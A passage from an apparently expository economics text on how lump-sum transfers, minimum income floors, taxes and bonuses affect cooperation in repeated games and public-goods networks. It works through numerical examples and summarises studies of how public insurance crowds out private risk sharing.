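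If all players contribute before and after the transfer, and each would spend the same share of extra income on the public good, a score for each player shows whether total contributions rise or fall, without solving the game again. A player's score equals 1 minus a times the sum of its neighbours' scores, where a is the share of extra income that goes to private consumption (here 1/2). This is Bonacich centrality, a measure of network position, with a negative weight on links. The players at the ends of the line score 1 and the middle player scores 0. An extra unit of income raises total contributions by (1 − a) times the recipient's score, which is 0.5 for an end player and 0 for the middle player. Moving income from a player with a low score to one with a higher score therefore raises the total.

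Allouch (2017), in *The cost of segregation in (social) networks*, found that the sum of utilities moves in the opposite direction to total contributions. In the last row of the table, total contributions fall to 5.5, but both end players gain, including the one that paid. Income does more good in the middle, even though fewer units are contributed, because the middle player's contribution reaches all three players and an end player's reaches only two. A designer who judged the scheme by total contributions would transfer income in the wrong direction.

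### When neutrality survives on a network

Allouch's 2015 paper shows that a small transfer is neutral if and only if it involves only contributors and the transfers to each player and its neighbours add up to zero. If every contributor changes its contribution by exactly its transfer, no one's private consumption changes. Each player's local public good then changes by the sum of the transfers in its neighbourhood, so it stays the same only if that sum is zero.

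Balanced transfers exist on some networks that are very different from a group in which everyone is linked. Allouch and King give the example of five players in a line, where the first and fourth each pay 1 and the second and fifth each receive 1. With incomes of 6, 8, 8, 8 and 6, everyone contributes 2 before the transfer. Afterwards they contribute 1, 3, 2, 1 and 3, and nobody's consumption has changed.

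They also show that a transfer affects players only through these neighbourhood sums, so two different transfers can have identical effects. On the same line, moving 1 from the first player to the second gives a sum of 1 in the third player's neighbourhood and 0 in all the others, and so does moving 1 from the fifth player to the fourth. Either transfer changes the five players' consumption from 4, 6, 6, 6 and 4 to 4.5, 5, 7.5, 5 and 4.5. The third player gains the most, without paying or receiving anything.

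Neutrality for every small transfer within a set of contributors is much rarer. It requires all of them to be linked to one another and to exactly the same outsiders. Total contributions stay the same whatever the players' tastes if and only if all contributors are linked to one another. With the logarithmic utility used here, the total also stays the same when every contributor has the same number k of contributing neighbours. Each player's private consumption and local public good add up to its income plus its neighbours' contributions, and summing over all players shows that total contributions equal total income divided by k + 2.

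In some networks a neutral scheme collects more than it pays out, and the designer can use the surplus to make everyone better off. In Allouch and King's example, two central players are linked to each other, and each is also linked to two outer players who have no other links. Each outer player pays 1 and each central player receives 1. The transfers to each player and its neighbours sum to zero, so nobody's consumption changes, but the designer collects 4 and pays out 2. The surplus arises because contributions shift to the central players, and a central player's contribution benefits four people, including itself, while an outer player's benefits two.

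Networks can also weaken the effect of redistribution without making it strictly neutral. Allouch's 2017 paper considers contributors who are more densely linked within groups than between them. As such a network grows, the average welfare gain per unit of income transferred shrinks towards zero.

### Testing a transfer on the hub and its leaves

A designer can test a proposed lump-sum transfer in three steps.

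1. Work out who contributes without the transfer. If it touches a non-contributor, or takes more from someone than that player contributes, it will change the outcome.
2. For each player, add its own transfer to those of its neighbours. If every sum is zero and the first step raised no problem, the transfer will do nothing.
3. Otherwise, solve the game again, check whether it has more than one equilibrium, and compare each player's consumption with what it was before.

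Suppose the hub earns 12 and each of its four leaves earns 3 by cooperating, and they can now spend this income on local public goods. The hub contributes 6 and the leaves contribute nothing, so a transfer from the hub to the leaves fails the first step. No transfer in this network could pass the second step either. To balance a leaf's neighbourhood, the leaf must receive exactly what the hub pays. But if all four leaves receive that amount, the hub's neighbourhood has a net gain of three times that amount.

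The third step shows what happens when the designer takes money from the hub and splits it equally among the leaves.

| Taken from hub | Incomes: hub, leaf | Contributions: hub, leaf | Hub's private consumption and local public good | Each leaf's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 3 | 6, 0 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 6 |
| 2 | 10, 3.5 | 5, 0 | 5 and 5 | 3.5 and 5 |
| 4 | 8, 4 | between 4, 0 and 0, 2 | from 4 and 4 to 8 and 8 | from 4 and 4 to 2 and 2 |
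| 6 | 6, 4.5 | 0, 2.25 | 6 and 9 | 2.25 and 2.25 |

Taking 2 from the hub and splitting it among the leaves makes everyone worse off. Each leaf gains 0.5 of private consumption but loses 1 unit of the hub's contribution, so its utility falls from ln 18 to ln 17.5. If a single leaf received the whole 2, it would gain, but the others would be worse off.

With a transfer of 4, which gave incomes of 8 and 4 earlier, the designer cannot predict the result because any contribution by the hub from 0 to 4 is an equilibrium, with the leaves making up part of the difference. Allouch's condition for a unique equilibrium requires players to spend more than a certain share of extra income on the public good. That share is about 0.29 for the line of three and 0.5 for a hub with four leaves. Players with logarithmic utility spend exactly 0.5, so they meet the condition on the line but not on the hub with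 four leaves.

If the hub pays more than 4, the roles reverse, and the leaves contribute while the hub free-rides on them. The hub is therefore better off after paying 6 than it was before the scheme. Total contributions rise from 6 to 9, but each leaf has less of both goods than before.

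## Setting the minimum guarantee

A universal payment is a lump-sum transfer, so it leaves the critical discount factor of a risk-neutral player, one who values each extra unit of income equally, at 1/2. A minimum guarantee can change it, because a leaf that cooperates earns too much to receive anything but gets a top-up if its partner stops cooperating.

### How a floor weakens punishment

Suppose the guarantee tops up any income below a floor m, which is at least 1 and at most 3. A leaf still earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by cheating. Once the hub retaliates, the leaf has m instead of 1, and no harsher punishment exists because the guarantee brings the leaf up to m whatever it does. Cooperation therefore needs

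δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − m) = 2/(5 − m).

The lowest discount factor at which a leaf will cooperate is 1/2 with a floor of 1, 2/3 with a floor of 2 and 4/5 with a floor of 2.5. With a floor of 3, a leaf loses nothing when the hub retaliates, so it will cheat however patient it is.

The highest floor at which the leaves still cooperate is 5 − 2/δ, or 1.67 at δ = 0.6 and 2.33 at δ = 0.75. A higher floor makes the leaves poorer because they stop cooperating. With δ = 0.6 and a floor of 2, each leaf's income falls from 3 to 2, and the scheme has to pay 1 a round to each of four leaves that needed no help before.

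A floor harms cooperation more when players forgive. If they resume cooperating after two rounds of punishment, a cheat loses only 3 − m in each of those rounds, so cooperation needs (3 − m)(δ + δ²) ≥ 2. The critical discount factor rises from 0.62 without a floor to 0.76 at a floor of 1.5. At a floor of 2, no player is patient enough to cooperate.

A universal payment of 1 protects a leaf as well as a floor of 2, since either leaves it with 2 after cooperation breaks down. But the universal payment keeps the critical discount factor at 1/2. It costs 5 every round for the five players, while the floor pays out nothing as long as everyone cooperates.

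A guarantee that shrinks gradually as income rises falls between the two. Suppose each player receives a transfer of 2 minus half its income, and nothing once its income reaches 4. A leaf then gets 5 from cheating, 3.5 from cooperating and 2.5 after cooperation breaks down, so its critical discount factor is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. A floor of 2.5 leaves the leaf with the same payoff after a breakdown but raises the factor to 0.8.

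*The biased interaction game* (Mercy and Neil, 2025) simulates fifty agents who repeatedly compete for shares of a pot while a tax takes the same percentage of everyone's wealth. It compares payments to the poorest group with equal payments to all. The simulations measure inequality, not cooperation. Payments to the poorest group reduced inequality at a lower tax rate than equal payments did, but even a 1 percent tax blurred the line between that group and the one above it, which made it hard to judge who qualified.

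### What a low floor can do

A floor below 1 leaves the punishment payoff alone, because a leaf that retaliates earns 1 anyway. It does help a player who cooperates and meets a defector, since that player would otherwise earn 0. At δ = 0.75, punishing permanently is now worth m + 3 instead of 3 against a permanent defector, and the other payoffs for the whole game stay the same. If a share p of possible partners are permanent punishers, joining them is at least as good when

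12p + (m + 3)(1 − p) ≥ 8p + 4(1 − p), or p ≥ (1 − m)/(5 − m).

The critical share is 20 percent without a floor, 11 percent at a floor of 0.5 and zero at a floor of 1. A leaf with a floor of 1 risks nothing by cooperating first, so it no longer has to believe that enough others will cooperate. Raising the floor above 1 cannot make cooperation easier to start and makes it harder to sustain.

One reason to set the floor slightly below 1 is that, with a floor of 1 or more, a leaf facing a defecting hub has the same income whether it retaliates or keeps cooperating, so the hub may doubt that it will retaliate. A floor of 0.9 makes retaliation worth 0.1 a round to the leaf and still cuts the critical share to about 2 percent.

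### Combining the floor with a tax

The 50 percent tax on income above 3 lowered a leaf's critical discount factor from 1/2 to 1/3. With a tax rate t and a floor of at least 1, the factor is

(2 − 2t)/(5 − 2t − m).

| Floor | Leaf, no tax | Leaf, 50% tax on income above 3 | Hub, with or without the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
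| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no cooperation | no cooperation | 0.50 |

For leaves with a discount factor of 0.4, the highest floor that preserves cooperation is 3t, where t is the tax rate, provided that t is at least one third. A 50 percent tax therefore allows a floor of up to 1.5, and a floor of 2 would cancel the cooperation gained from that tax. Sustaining cooperation with a floor of 2 requires a tax rate of about 67 percent.

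None of these floors changes the hub's critical discount factor, because the hub earns 4 a round even when everyone defects. Once the floor is above 1, the leaves need a higher discount factor than the hub to cooperate. At δ = 0.6, with a floor of 2 and no tax, the hub would be willing to cooperate but the leaves would not.

The hub's tax threshold worked better when the designer scaled it by the number of links, but scaling the guarantee this way makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the guarantee promised the hub m for each of its four links, the hub would have 4m after cooperation broke down, and its critical discount factor would also rise to 2/(5 − m).

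A floor does little to reassure a hub deciding whether to cooperate first. If the hub cooperates with all four leaves and only one reciprocates, it earns 3 and receives no top-up. The hub can reason, however, that leaves with a floor of 1 risk nothing by cooperating. If players in this network always copy a neighbour who earns more, no floor up to 3 changes whom they copy, because a defecting leaf with a cooperative partner still earns 5.

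### Public insurance and private insurance

Economists have found the same effect in insurance. Suppose two households agree that whichever has the better year will help the other. The lucky household would rather keep its money, and only the prospect of losing future help stops it. If a government already protects households against bad years, that prospect deters them less.

Krueger and Perri (2010) built a model of this kind in *Public versus Private Risk Sharing*. Households with uncertain incomes can sign any insurance contract, but the only penalty for breaking one is exclusion from all future insurance. A proportional tax, which households cannot avoid, funds an equal payment to everyone. This policy would leave the critical discount factor of a risk-neutral leaf at 1/2. It matters here because the households dislike risk, and the policy makes their incomes less risky both inside and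 outside the private agreement.

A version with two households shows the mechanism. In each round one household earns 1.6 and the other 0.4, with equal chances. They value consumption as its logarithm, cannot save, and have a discount factor of 0.8. If they share everything, each consumes 1 in every round, which is worth ln 1 = 0. A lucky household that leaves gets ln 1.6 now and an average of (ln 1.6 + ln 0.4)/2 in every later round. Later rounds have a total weight of 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4, so leaving is worth

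ln 1.6 + 2(ln 1.6 + ln 0.4) = −0.42.

Before the tax, the lucky household stays in an agreement to share everything. After a 50 percent tax with equal payments, incomes are 1.3 and 0.7, and leaving is worth ln 1.3 + 2(ln 1.3 + ln 0.7) = 0.07. Staying is worth 0, so the lucky household would now leave. The households can sustain only a smaller transfer, which makes the lucky household just willing to stay.

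| Tax rate | After-tax incomes | Consumption with the best sustainable agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 and 0.40 | 1 and 1 |
| 25% | 1.45 and 0.55 | 1 and 1 |
| 50% | 1.30 and 0.70 | 1.10 and 0.90 |
| 67% | 1.20 and 0.80 | 1.20 and 0.80 |
| 100% | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Raising the tax rate to two thirds makes incomes safer, but it makes consumption no safer and eventually riskier. Private insurance has disappeared by the time the rate reaches two thirds.

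Krueger and Perri then simulated a large population whose income risk they estimated from US household data for 2000 to 2007. They measured total insurance by how much less consumption varied than pre-tax income. As the tax rate rose from 0 to 40 percent, private insurance fell at every discount factor they tried. Total insurance also fell when the discount factor was 0.95, hardly changed when it was 0.9, and rose when it was 0.8. The published version, *Public versus private risk sharing* (2011), gives conditions under which total insurance falls or rises.

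Patient leaves have the most cooperation to lose from a floor, just as patient households had the most private insurance to lose. With a discount factor of 0.4 and no tax, leaves defect anyway, so a floor of 2 destroys no cooperation and doubles their income from 1 to 2. With a discount factor of 0.6, the same floor ends cooperation that was worth 3 a round to each leaf.

### When private insurance does not depend on threats

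Krueger and Perri reached a different result when they assumed that insurance markets were missing. Households could only save and borrow through a single type of bond, up to a fixed limit of five times average income, and nobody relied on the threat of exclusion. A higher tax still reduced private protection, because households with safer incomes saved less as a precaution. But in every case they tried, this loss was smaller than the protection the tax provided, so total insurance improved.

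A designer therefore needs to know what sustains help between players. In the small network, only retaliation sustains it, and a guarantee weakens retaliation. If the leaves protected themselves by saving, a guarantee would replace some of their savings without making cooperation harder.

Even when exclusion is the only penalty, redistribution can strengthen private insurance. Broer (2011), in *Crowding out and crowding in*, notes that a redistributive tax makes leaving less attractive to rich households by lowering the income they would keep afterward. He finds that redistribution typically weakens private insurance when there are only two income levels, but can strengthen it when there are three or more, or when the economy has productive capital. With a realistic income process, moderate redistribution strengthened private insurance in a model with production but not in one without it.

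Broer also finds that it matters how long high and low incomes last. If the two households above changed places in only one round in ten, the one with the high income could expect to have it for 78 percent of its discounted future, so it would share little. It would consume 1.51 without a tax and 1.30 with a 50 percent tax. The tax would still end private insurance, but there would be so little of it that consumption would become safer overall.

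Hidden incomes weaken the case for redistribution. Broer, Kapička and Klein (2015), in *Consumption Risk Sharing with Private Information and Limited Enforcement*, assume that neither the government nor private insurers can observe household incomes. Insurers then adjust their payments to offset an income tax exactly, so the tax matters only through its effect on households that leave their insurance contracts. These households can report whichever income carries the lowest tax, so only that lowest tax counts, and a more redistributive income tax cannot raise welfare. A consumption tax avoids the problem because people pay it when they spend hidden income. In the paper's simulations, a consumption tax reduced the variation in consumption.

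Their comparison with US data also suggests caution about the size of the effect. Household consumption changes by about 0.22 percent when earnings change by 1 percent, and their own model matches this figure. With their income process, a model in which exclusion is the only obstacle predicts no change in consumption, because private insurance is complete. A model that overstates private insurance may also overstate how much of it public insurance can destroy.

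### Evidence that public help displaces private help

The evidence supports the mechanism but not its most pessimistic form. *Limited commitment and crowding out of private transfers* tests the mechanism directly, using a randomised transfer programme in Mexico. Public transfers displaced more private transfers in villages where incomes varied less. The theory predicts this, because losing a neighbour's help is a smaller threat to someone whose income is steady.

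*Do Public Program Benefits Crowd Out Private Transfers in Developing Countries?* (2020) reports Schoeni's estimate that each dollar of unemployment insurance in the United States reduced transfers from older parents to their adult children by 20 to 40 cents, leaving recipients better protected on balance. The review describes such responses as relatively small in developed countries, but notes that they may differ in developing countries, where family ties can be stronger and public programmes newer.

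Lin, Liu and Meng (2014), in *The crowding-out effect of formal insurance on informal risk sharing*, tested in a laboratory whether formal insurance reduces the help people give each other. Their model predicted that this help would often fall by more than the insurance provided. Participants did help each other less, but the reduction was no larger than the insurance, and total protection did not fall significantly.

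### Income mobility and the planner's choice

In the model of Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado, the set of incomes stays fixed, but players may change places in the income ranking between rounds. They pay into a shared pool because they may become poor themselves. If anyone pays less than the norm prescribes, everyone permanently stops paying.

Take two players with incomes of 0.7 and 0.3, logarithmic utility and a norm of giving everything. Each consumes 0.5. A richer player that withholds its payment has 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 for one round, after which each player lives on its own income. If the two are equally likely to hold either income in the next round, cooperation needs

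ln 0.5 ≥ (1 − δ) ln 0.85 + δ(ln 0.7 + ln 0.3)/2, or δ ≥ 0.86.

The critical discount factor rises to 0.91 if they change places with probability one quarter, and to 0.96 if the probability is one tenth. Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado prove that, in general, more mobility makes cooperation easier to sustain.

A minimum guarantee insures the richer player against the same fall in income as the pool does, which weakens the incentive to share. Suppose an outsider tops up the poorer player's income to 0.35 whenever the pool has broken down. If each player is equally likely to hold either income, the critical discount factor rises from 0.86 to 0.98. With a floor of 0.4, average utility is −0.64 without the pool and −0.69 with it, so the players cannot sustain the pool however patient they are.

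The norm can also have richer players give a larger share of their income. Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado set the share of income that a player gives equal to that income raised to a power β, with all incomes adding up to 1. They call the norm regressive when β is below 1 and progressive when it is above 1. These labels are misleading, because the share rises with income for any β above 0. A higher β also reduces what everyone gives. With incomes of 0.7 and 0.3, the players give 70 and 30 percent at β = 1 but only 49 and 9 percent at β = 2. Results for more progressive norms therefore partly reflect smaller contributions.

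Rising inequality can make cooperation harder to sustain only if β is above 1. Even then, the effect reverses at high levels of inequality, because the richest player has more to fear from losing its position. Greater mobility strengthens this fear.

Another question is which norm would survive if groups that failed to cooperate died out or found no imitators. In simulations, the norm that required the least patience became more progressive as inequality rose from a low level, then less progressive once inequality was high. More mobility always made it less progressive.

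Mobility and the norm can also affect the proportional tax that the government sets in this model. If some rate makes voluntary giving just sustainable, that rate falls as mobility, inequality or the progressivity of the norm rises, because voluntary giving then provides more of the redistribution. If no rate makes voluntary giving sustainable, neither mobility nor the norm affects the best tax, because the government is the only source of redistribution.

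The rule of setting the tax rate just high enough to sustain giving cannot hold for every norm. If players give everything, their consumption is already equal, and a tax that loses part of its revenue only makes them poorer. A government would do best with no tax, provided the players were patient enough to cooperate without one. The rule makes more sense when the norm leaves some inequality for the tax to reduce.

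One of their numerical examples is also hard to reconcile with their main result. In that example, which has three players, a discount factor of 0.7 and a 9 percent loss of revenue, halving mobility allowed cooperation to begin at a lower level of inequality, although mobility is supposed to help cooperation. The direction of the tax rule is therefore worth testing before a designer relies on it.

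### Conditional guarantees

Withholding the guarantee from players who cheat may not solve this problem, depending on how the condition is written. If the scheme tops up only players who cooperate in the current round, a leaf that has cheated can return to cooperating while the hub punishes it, earn 0 and collect the full floor, so its punishment payoff is still m. The rule also undermines the leaves' threats against the hub, because when m is above 1, a leaf that the hub has cheated earns m by continuing to cooperate and only 1 by retaliating.

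The scheme should instead deny the guarantee to any player that was the first to defect on a link. The income of a leaf that cheats then falls to 1, and its critical discount factor returns to 1/2 for any floor up to 3. A leaf that the hub cheated first keeps the guarantee even if it retaliates. With the 50 percent tax on income above 3, a leaf's critical discount factor is 1/3 again. This rule requires a reliable record of who defected first, and it punishes accidental defection as harshly as deliberate defection.

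Unemployment insurance uses a similar condition. Canadian law disqualifies people who lose their jobs through misconduct. In one case before the Social Security Tribunal of Canada, an employer dismissed a worker under its COVID-19 vaccination policy, although she was willing to take a vaccine then awaiting approval. The benefits commission accepted that this was misconduct and refused to pay her. Most US states also apply a misconduct test. NELP's *Defining Misconduct Fairly* reports that 2.7 million claims in 2012 required a ruling on a dismissal. Deciding who broke off a relationship can be costly and contentious even when officials can question both sides.

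### Time limits

A time limit restores part of the punishment without any need to decide who was at fault. Suppose a leaf can receive a floor of 2 for only L rounds after cooperation breaks down, and has 1 a round after that. Under GRIM, cooperation needs

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 2δ(1 − δ^L) + δ^(L+1), which simplifies to 3δ + δ^(L+1) ≥ 2.

The critical discount factor is 0.56 if the guarantee lasts one round, 0.60 for two rounds and 0.62 for three, compared with 0.67 if it has no time limit. A permanent floor of 3 rules out cooperation, but a floor of 3 that lasts one round allows it if δ ≥ 0.62. One round is also long enough to protect a leaf that cooperates first and meets a defector, since the leaf retaliates from the second round on.

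The limit works only if the players do not soon go back to cooperating after a breakdown. If they punish for two rounds and then resume cooperation, a guarantee that lasts two rounds and renews with each breakdown covers the whole punishment, and a floor of 2 again makes cooperation impossible. A lifetime limit would prevent this. Krueger and Perri note a similar issue in the United States, where major lenders usually deny credit for about seven years to people who declare bankruptcy. Their model assumes permanent exclusion, which they acknowledge may overstate the punishment.

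People may also respond to the end of a guarantee in ways that these calculations miss. In *Formal insurance and informal risk sharing dynamics*, Lin, Meng and Weng (2020) introduced formal insurance into a repeated laboratory game and then removed it without warning. Participants shared risk significantly better after the removal, mainly in pairs where only one member had been insured. The paper attributes this to a change in how much participants cared about each other.

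### Risk aversion

Risk-averse players can keep cooperating with a higher floor, because a fall in income hurts them more. For a leaf with the logarithmic utility that Spagnolo used, a floor of 2 raises the critical discount factor from 0.37 to (ln 6 − ln 4)/(ln 6 − ln 3) = 0.58, while a risk-neutral leaf with the same floor needs 0.67. At δ = 0.5, the risk-averse leaf cooperates with a floor of up to 1.67, compared with 1 for the risk-neutral leaf. A universal payment still has an advantage when players are risk-averse. A payment of 1 gives the risk-averse leaf the same income of 2 after a breakdown as the floor does, but raises its critical discount factor only to 0.40.

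Laczó (2008), in *Riskiness, Risk Aversion, and Risk Sharing*, proves a related result for two people who insure each other. If their combined income is constant, they can share everything at a lower discount factor when they are more averse to risk or when their individual incomes vary more. In the example of the two households, a 50 percent tax raised the discount factor needed for full sharing to 0.85 under logarithmic utility. If the households are more averse to risk and value consumption c as −1/c, the factor needed after the tax is only 0.70, so households with a discount factor of 0.8 would continue to share everything.

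Her results also show that a universal payment from outside the group does not affect private insurance if people's dislike of a gamble depends only on the amount at stake, because the payment leaves the variation in their incomes unchanged. If their dislike depends only on the percentage of their income at stake, the payment makes private insurance harder to sustain, because the same variation is now a smaller percentage of their income.

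## Funding the scheme and identifying cooperators

A scheme that balances its budget while everyone cooperates may run short once cooperation breaks down. In the small network with a 50 percent tax on total income above 3 and a floor of 2, only the hub pays tax unless a leaf cheats, and the hub's income falls by 2 for each leaf with which it ends up in mutual defection.

| Leaves in mutual defection with the hub | Hub's income | Tax collected | Top-ups owed | Balance |
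|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4.5 | 0 | +4.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.5 | 1 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.5 | 2 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | −3.5 |

When the hub punishes a single leaf, the scheme can fund that leaf's top-up, which weakens the punishment. In a general collapse, when every leaf needs a top-up, the scheme has 0.5 to meet claims of 4. No tax on current income could close this gap, because the five players together earn 8, while a floor of 2 for each requires 10.

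A reserve would cover the deficit for a while. Full cooperation brings in 4.5 a round and a general collapse costs 3.5 a round, so the savings from seven cooperative rounds would cover nine rounds of collapse. If the guarantee lasted only one round after each breakdown, a reserve of 3.5 would be enough.

The tax schedules that best deter the hub raise little money. With a tax-free allowance of 3 per link, the scheme collects nothing while everyone cooperates. It also collects nothing while the hub punishes one leaf, because the hub's income of 10 is below its allowance of 12, but the scheme then owes that leaf 1. A designer who wanted both this schedule and a floor of 2 would need a second source of money, such as a proportional tax of about 5 percent to support one punished leaf.

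### Paying only cooperators

The designer could also spend the revenue on rewarding cooperation. Suppose that the players' discount factor is 0.4 and the designer drops the floor of 2 because it would stop leaves this impatient from cooperating. The tax on total income above 3 then makes cooperation worthwhile for the leaves but not for the hub, whose critical discount factor stays at 0.5. The designer could therefore pay the hub a tax-free bonus of 0.2 a round for each leaf with which it cooperates. If the hub cheated all four leaves, it would gain 11.5 − 7.5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and lose 7.5 + 0.8 − 3.5 = 4.8 in each later round. Its critical discount factor would fall to 3.2/8 = 0.4, and the bonuses would cost 0.8 out of revenue of 4.5.

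The bonus can be this small because the leaves' retaliation still provides most of the deterrent. *Should the government reward cooperation?* (Schweitzer, Verginer and Vaccario, 2020) studies a population without retaliation. In each round, every agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with n randomly chosen others and makes the same move against all of them. A government taxes all income, including bonuses, at a rate t and pays a bonus b to every agent it identifies as a cooperator. It identifies each agent correctly with probability p.

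In the "local" version of the model, an agent compares what it can expect to earn from each move. If a share f of the population cooperates, defecting earns 5f + (1 − f) = 1 + 4f per game and cooperating earns 3f, a difference of 1 + f. A cooperator receives the bonus with probability p and a defector with probability 1 − p, so the bonus favours cooperation by (2p − 1)b on average. The two moves pay equally well at the critical bonus

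b = n(1 + f)/(2p − 1).

The tax takes the same share of income from cooperating as from defecting, so it cancels out when the two are compared. The critical bonus rises with the level of cooperation because a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector.

The government must also be able to pay. Agents earn 1 + 3f − f² per game on average, and each bonus costs the government only (1 − t)b, since it taxes part of the bonus back. With perfect identification, it can afford the critical bonus if

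t(1 + 3f − f²) ≥ (1 − t)f(1 + f).

Full cooperation therefore needs 3t ≥ 2(1 − t), or a tax rate of at least 40 percent. A 25 percent rate supports cooperation by at most half of the population. For a 30 percent rate, the formula gives 66 percent, although the paper reports 64. The paper's simulations closely matched its formulas.

At a 40 percent tax rate, an agent with four partners in a fully cooperative population earns 12 from its games and a bonus of 8, then pays 8 in tax and keeps 12. Cooperators therefore fund their own bonuses, and the scheme works because a defector would lose the bonus.

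Errors in identification make the scheme more expensive. When p is 0.75, the critical bonus doubles, so a 40 percent tax supports cooperation by only half the population, and a 25 percent tax cannot fund the critical bonus at any level of cooperation. The government's interests may also differ from the agents'. With a 40 percent tax and perfect identification, its surplus is largest when only 30 percent cooperate, although total income keeps rising until everyone does.

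### The cold-start problem

In the "global" version, agents compare the total income of all cooperators with the total income of all defectors, and tend to join the richer group. With perfect identification, the critical bonus becomes

b = n(1/f + 3 − 7f).

The required bonus falls as cooperation spreads, because a larger group has a larger total income. It reaches zero at f = 0.65 (0.643 in the paper). Beyond that point, cooperation grows without a bonus, so the government can lower the tax.

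The scheme is hard to start with few cooperators because the critical bonus grows without limit as their share, f, approaches zero. Schweitzer and colleagues call this the cold start problem. In their simulations, the population ended up with either almost full cooperation or almost none, depending on the tax rate and the initial share of cooperators. Their budget formula implies that a 25 percent tax can fund the critical bonus only if at least half the population cooperates at the start, and a 40 percent tax only if at least 32 percent does. A 50 percent tax can fund it from any positive starting share.

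That solution requires identifying cooperators accurately. If f is no greater than 1 − p, defectors as a group receive at least as much in mistaken bonuses as cooperators receive in correct ones, so a larger bonus does not help. With p = 0.75, more than a quarter of the population must therefore cooperate at the start, whatever the tax rate.

The hopeful part of the result also depends on agents caring about group totals. At f = 0.65, a defector earns 3.6 per game and a cooperator 1.95, so an agent that joins the cooperators because they are richer in total becomes poorer. Schweitzer and colleagues argue that people may find it easier to see which group is wealthier than to calculate their own prospects. But people who compared average incomes would conclude that they should join the defectors.

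### The minimum and the maximum bonus

Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer (2026), in *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation*, keep the tax, the bonus and the random partners but add the cost of running the scheme. They compare the minimum bonus that makes cooperation worthwhile with the maximum that the government can afford. The minimum is the critical bonus of the local version. The maximum is

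[t·n(1 + 3f − f²) − I(p) − (1 − f)c] / {(1 − t)[fp + (1 − f)(1 − p)]},

where I(p) is the cost per agent of identifying cooperators with accuracy p, and c is the cost of repairing the damage that each defector causes. The last bracket in the denominator is the share of agents who receive a bonus, rightly or wrongly.

Take four interactions per round, 70 percent cooperation and, for now, no administrative costs.

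| | Perfect identification | 70 percent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum bonus | 4 × 1.7 = 6.8 | 6.8/0.4 = 17 |
| Bonuses paid per 100 agents | 70 | 58 |
| Of these, paid to defectors | 0 | 9 |
| Maximum bonus at a 40 percent tax | 9.9 | 12.0 |
| Lowest tax rate that funds the minimum bonus | 31% | 49% |

At 70 percent accuracy and a bonus of 17, a cooperator earns 8.4 from its games and expects 0.7 × 17 = 11.9 in bonus, while a defector earns 15.2 and expects 0.3 × 17 = 5.1, so both total 20.3. Although only 9 of the 58 bonuses go to defectors, the minimum bonus is 2.5 times what it is under perfect identification, because the government also fails to pay 30 percent of cooperators. When most agents cooperate, poor identification raises the maximum bonus because the government pays fewer agents, but at a 40 percent tax the maximum is still below 17.

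If the government could pay a bonus of 17 regardless of its budget, cooperation would settle at 70 percent, because defecting pays more above that level and cooperating pays more below it. At this accuracy in identifying cooperators, agents who always choose the better-paid move would all defect if the bonus were below 10 and all cooperate if it were above 20.

### When agents make mistakes

Vaccario and colleagues also consider agents who sometimes choose the worse-paid move. The larger the difference in expected income, the less often they do so, and β again sets how sharply they respond. To hold cooperation at f, the government must then pay the minimum bonus plus

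ln(f/(1 − f)) / [(2p − 1)β].

With β = 1, the bonus in the example rises from 6.8 to 7.6 under perfect identification and from 17 to 19.1 at 70 percent accuracy. When fewer than half of the agents cooperate, the extra term is negative, because random choices create more cooperators than they remove. As f approaches 1, the term grows without limit, so no finite bonus can sustain full cooperation. Cooperation reaches only about 84 percent with β = 1, four interactions, a 40 percent tax, and identification that is free and perfect.

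They also revise the "global" version so that agents respond to the ratio of the two groups' total incomes instead of the difference. When β = 1, the critical bonus is then the same as for agents who calculate perfectly, and it rises with cooperation. The condition from the earlier paper, under which bonuses eventually become unnecessary, returns only as β becomes very large. A government should therefore not expect cooperation to become self-sustaining just because it publishes the two groups' incomes.

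The cost of full cooperation also depends on how agents make mistakes. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) derive a similar logarithmic term for a finite population of N imitators, but divide it by N − 1. With 100 players and β = 1, raising the long-run frequency of cooperation to 99 percent adds less than 0.05 to the incentive for each player, whereas keeping 99 percent of agents cooperating in the model of Vaccario and colleagues adds 4.6. The difference arises because imitators who all cooperate have no defector to copy and are disturbed only by an occasional newcomer, while agents who choose independently keep making mistakes.

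Errors in judging other people's incomes can make incentives cheaper. In *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), cooperators and defectors misjudge each other's incomes when deciding whether to imitate each other. In one example, cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, and the institution divides its incentive equally between rewards and fines. Cooperators underestimate defectors' incomes by 50 percent, and defectors underestimate cooperators' by 10 percent. Without errors, the incentive must exceed 1 at every level of cooperation. With these errors, the paper's equation gives a threshold of 1.12 when almost nobody cooperates and 0.65 when almost everybody does, so starting cooperation takes a larger incentive but maintaining it takes a smaller one. In the model of Vaccario and colleagues,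 by contrast, the government's errors always raise the minimum bonus.

### Administrative costs

Vaccario and colleagues call the cost of repairing the damage from defection the mitigation cost, and give public health and environmental protection as examples. Because this cost is highest when few agents cooperate, it creates a tipping point. With a 40 percent tax, four interactions per agent and a mitigation cost of 2 per defector, each agent earns 4 and pays 1.6 in tax if everyone defects, which does not even cover the mitigation cost.

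The table gives the levels of cooperation at which the government can afford the minimum bonus, assuming that identifying cooperators costs nothing and that agents always choose the better-paid move.

| Accuracy | No mitigation cost | Mitigation cost of 2 per defector |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 to 100% | 10 to 100% |
| 90% | 0 to 89% | 22 to 81% |
| 85% | 0 to 81% | 40 to 57% |
| 75% | 0 to 50% | never |

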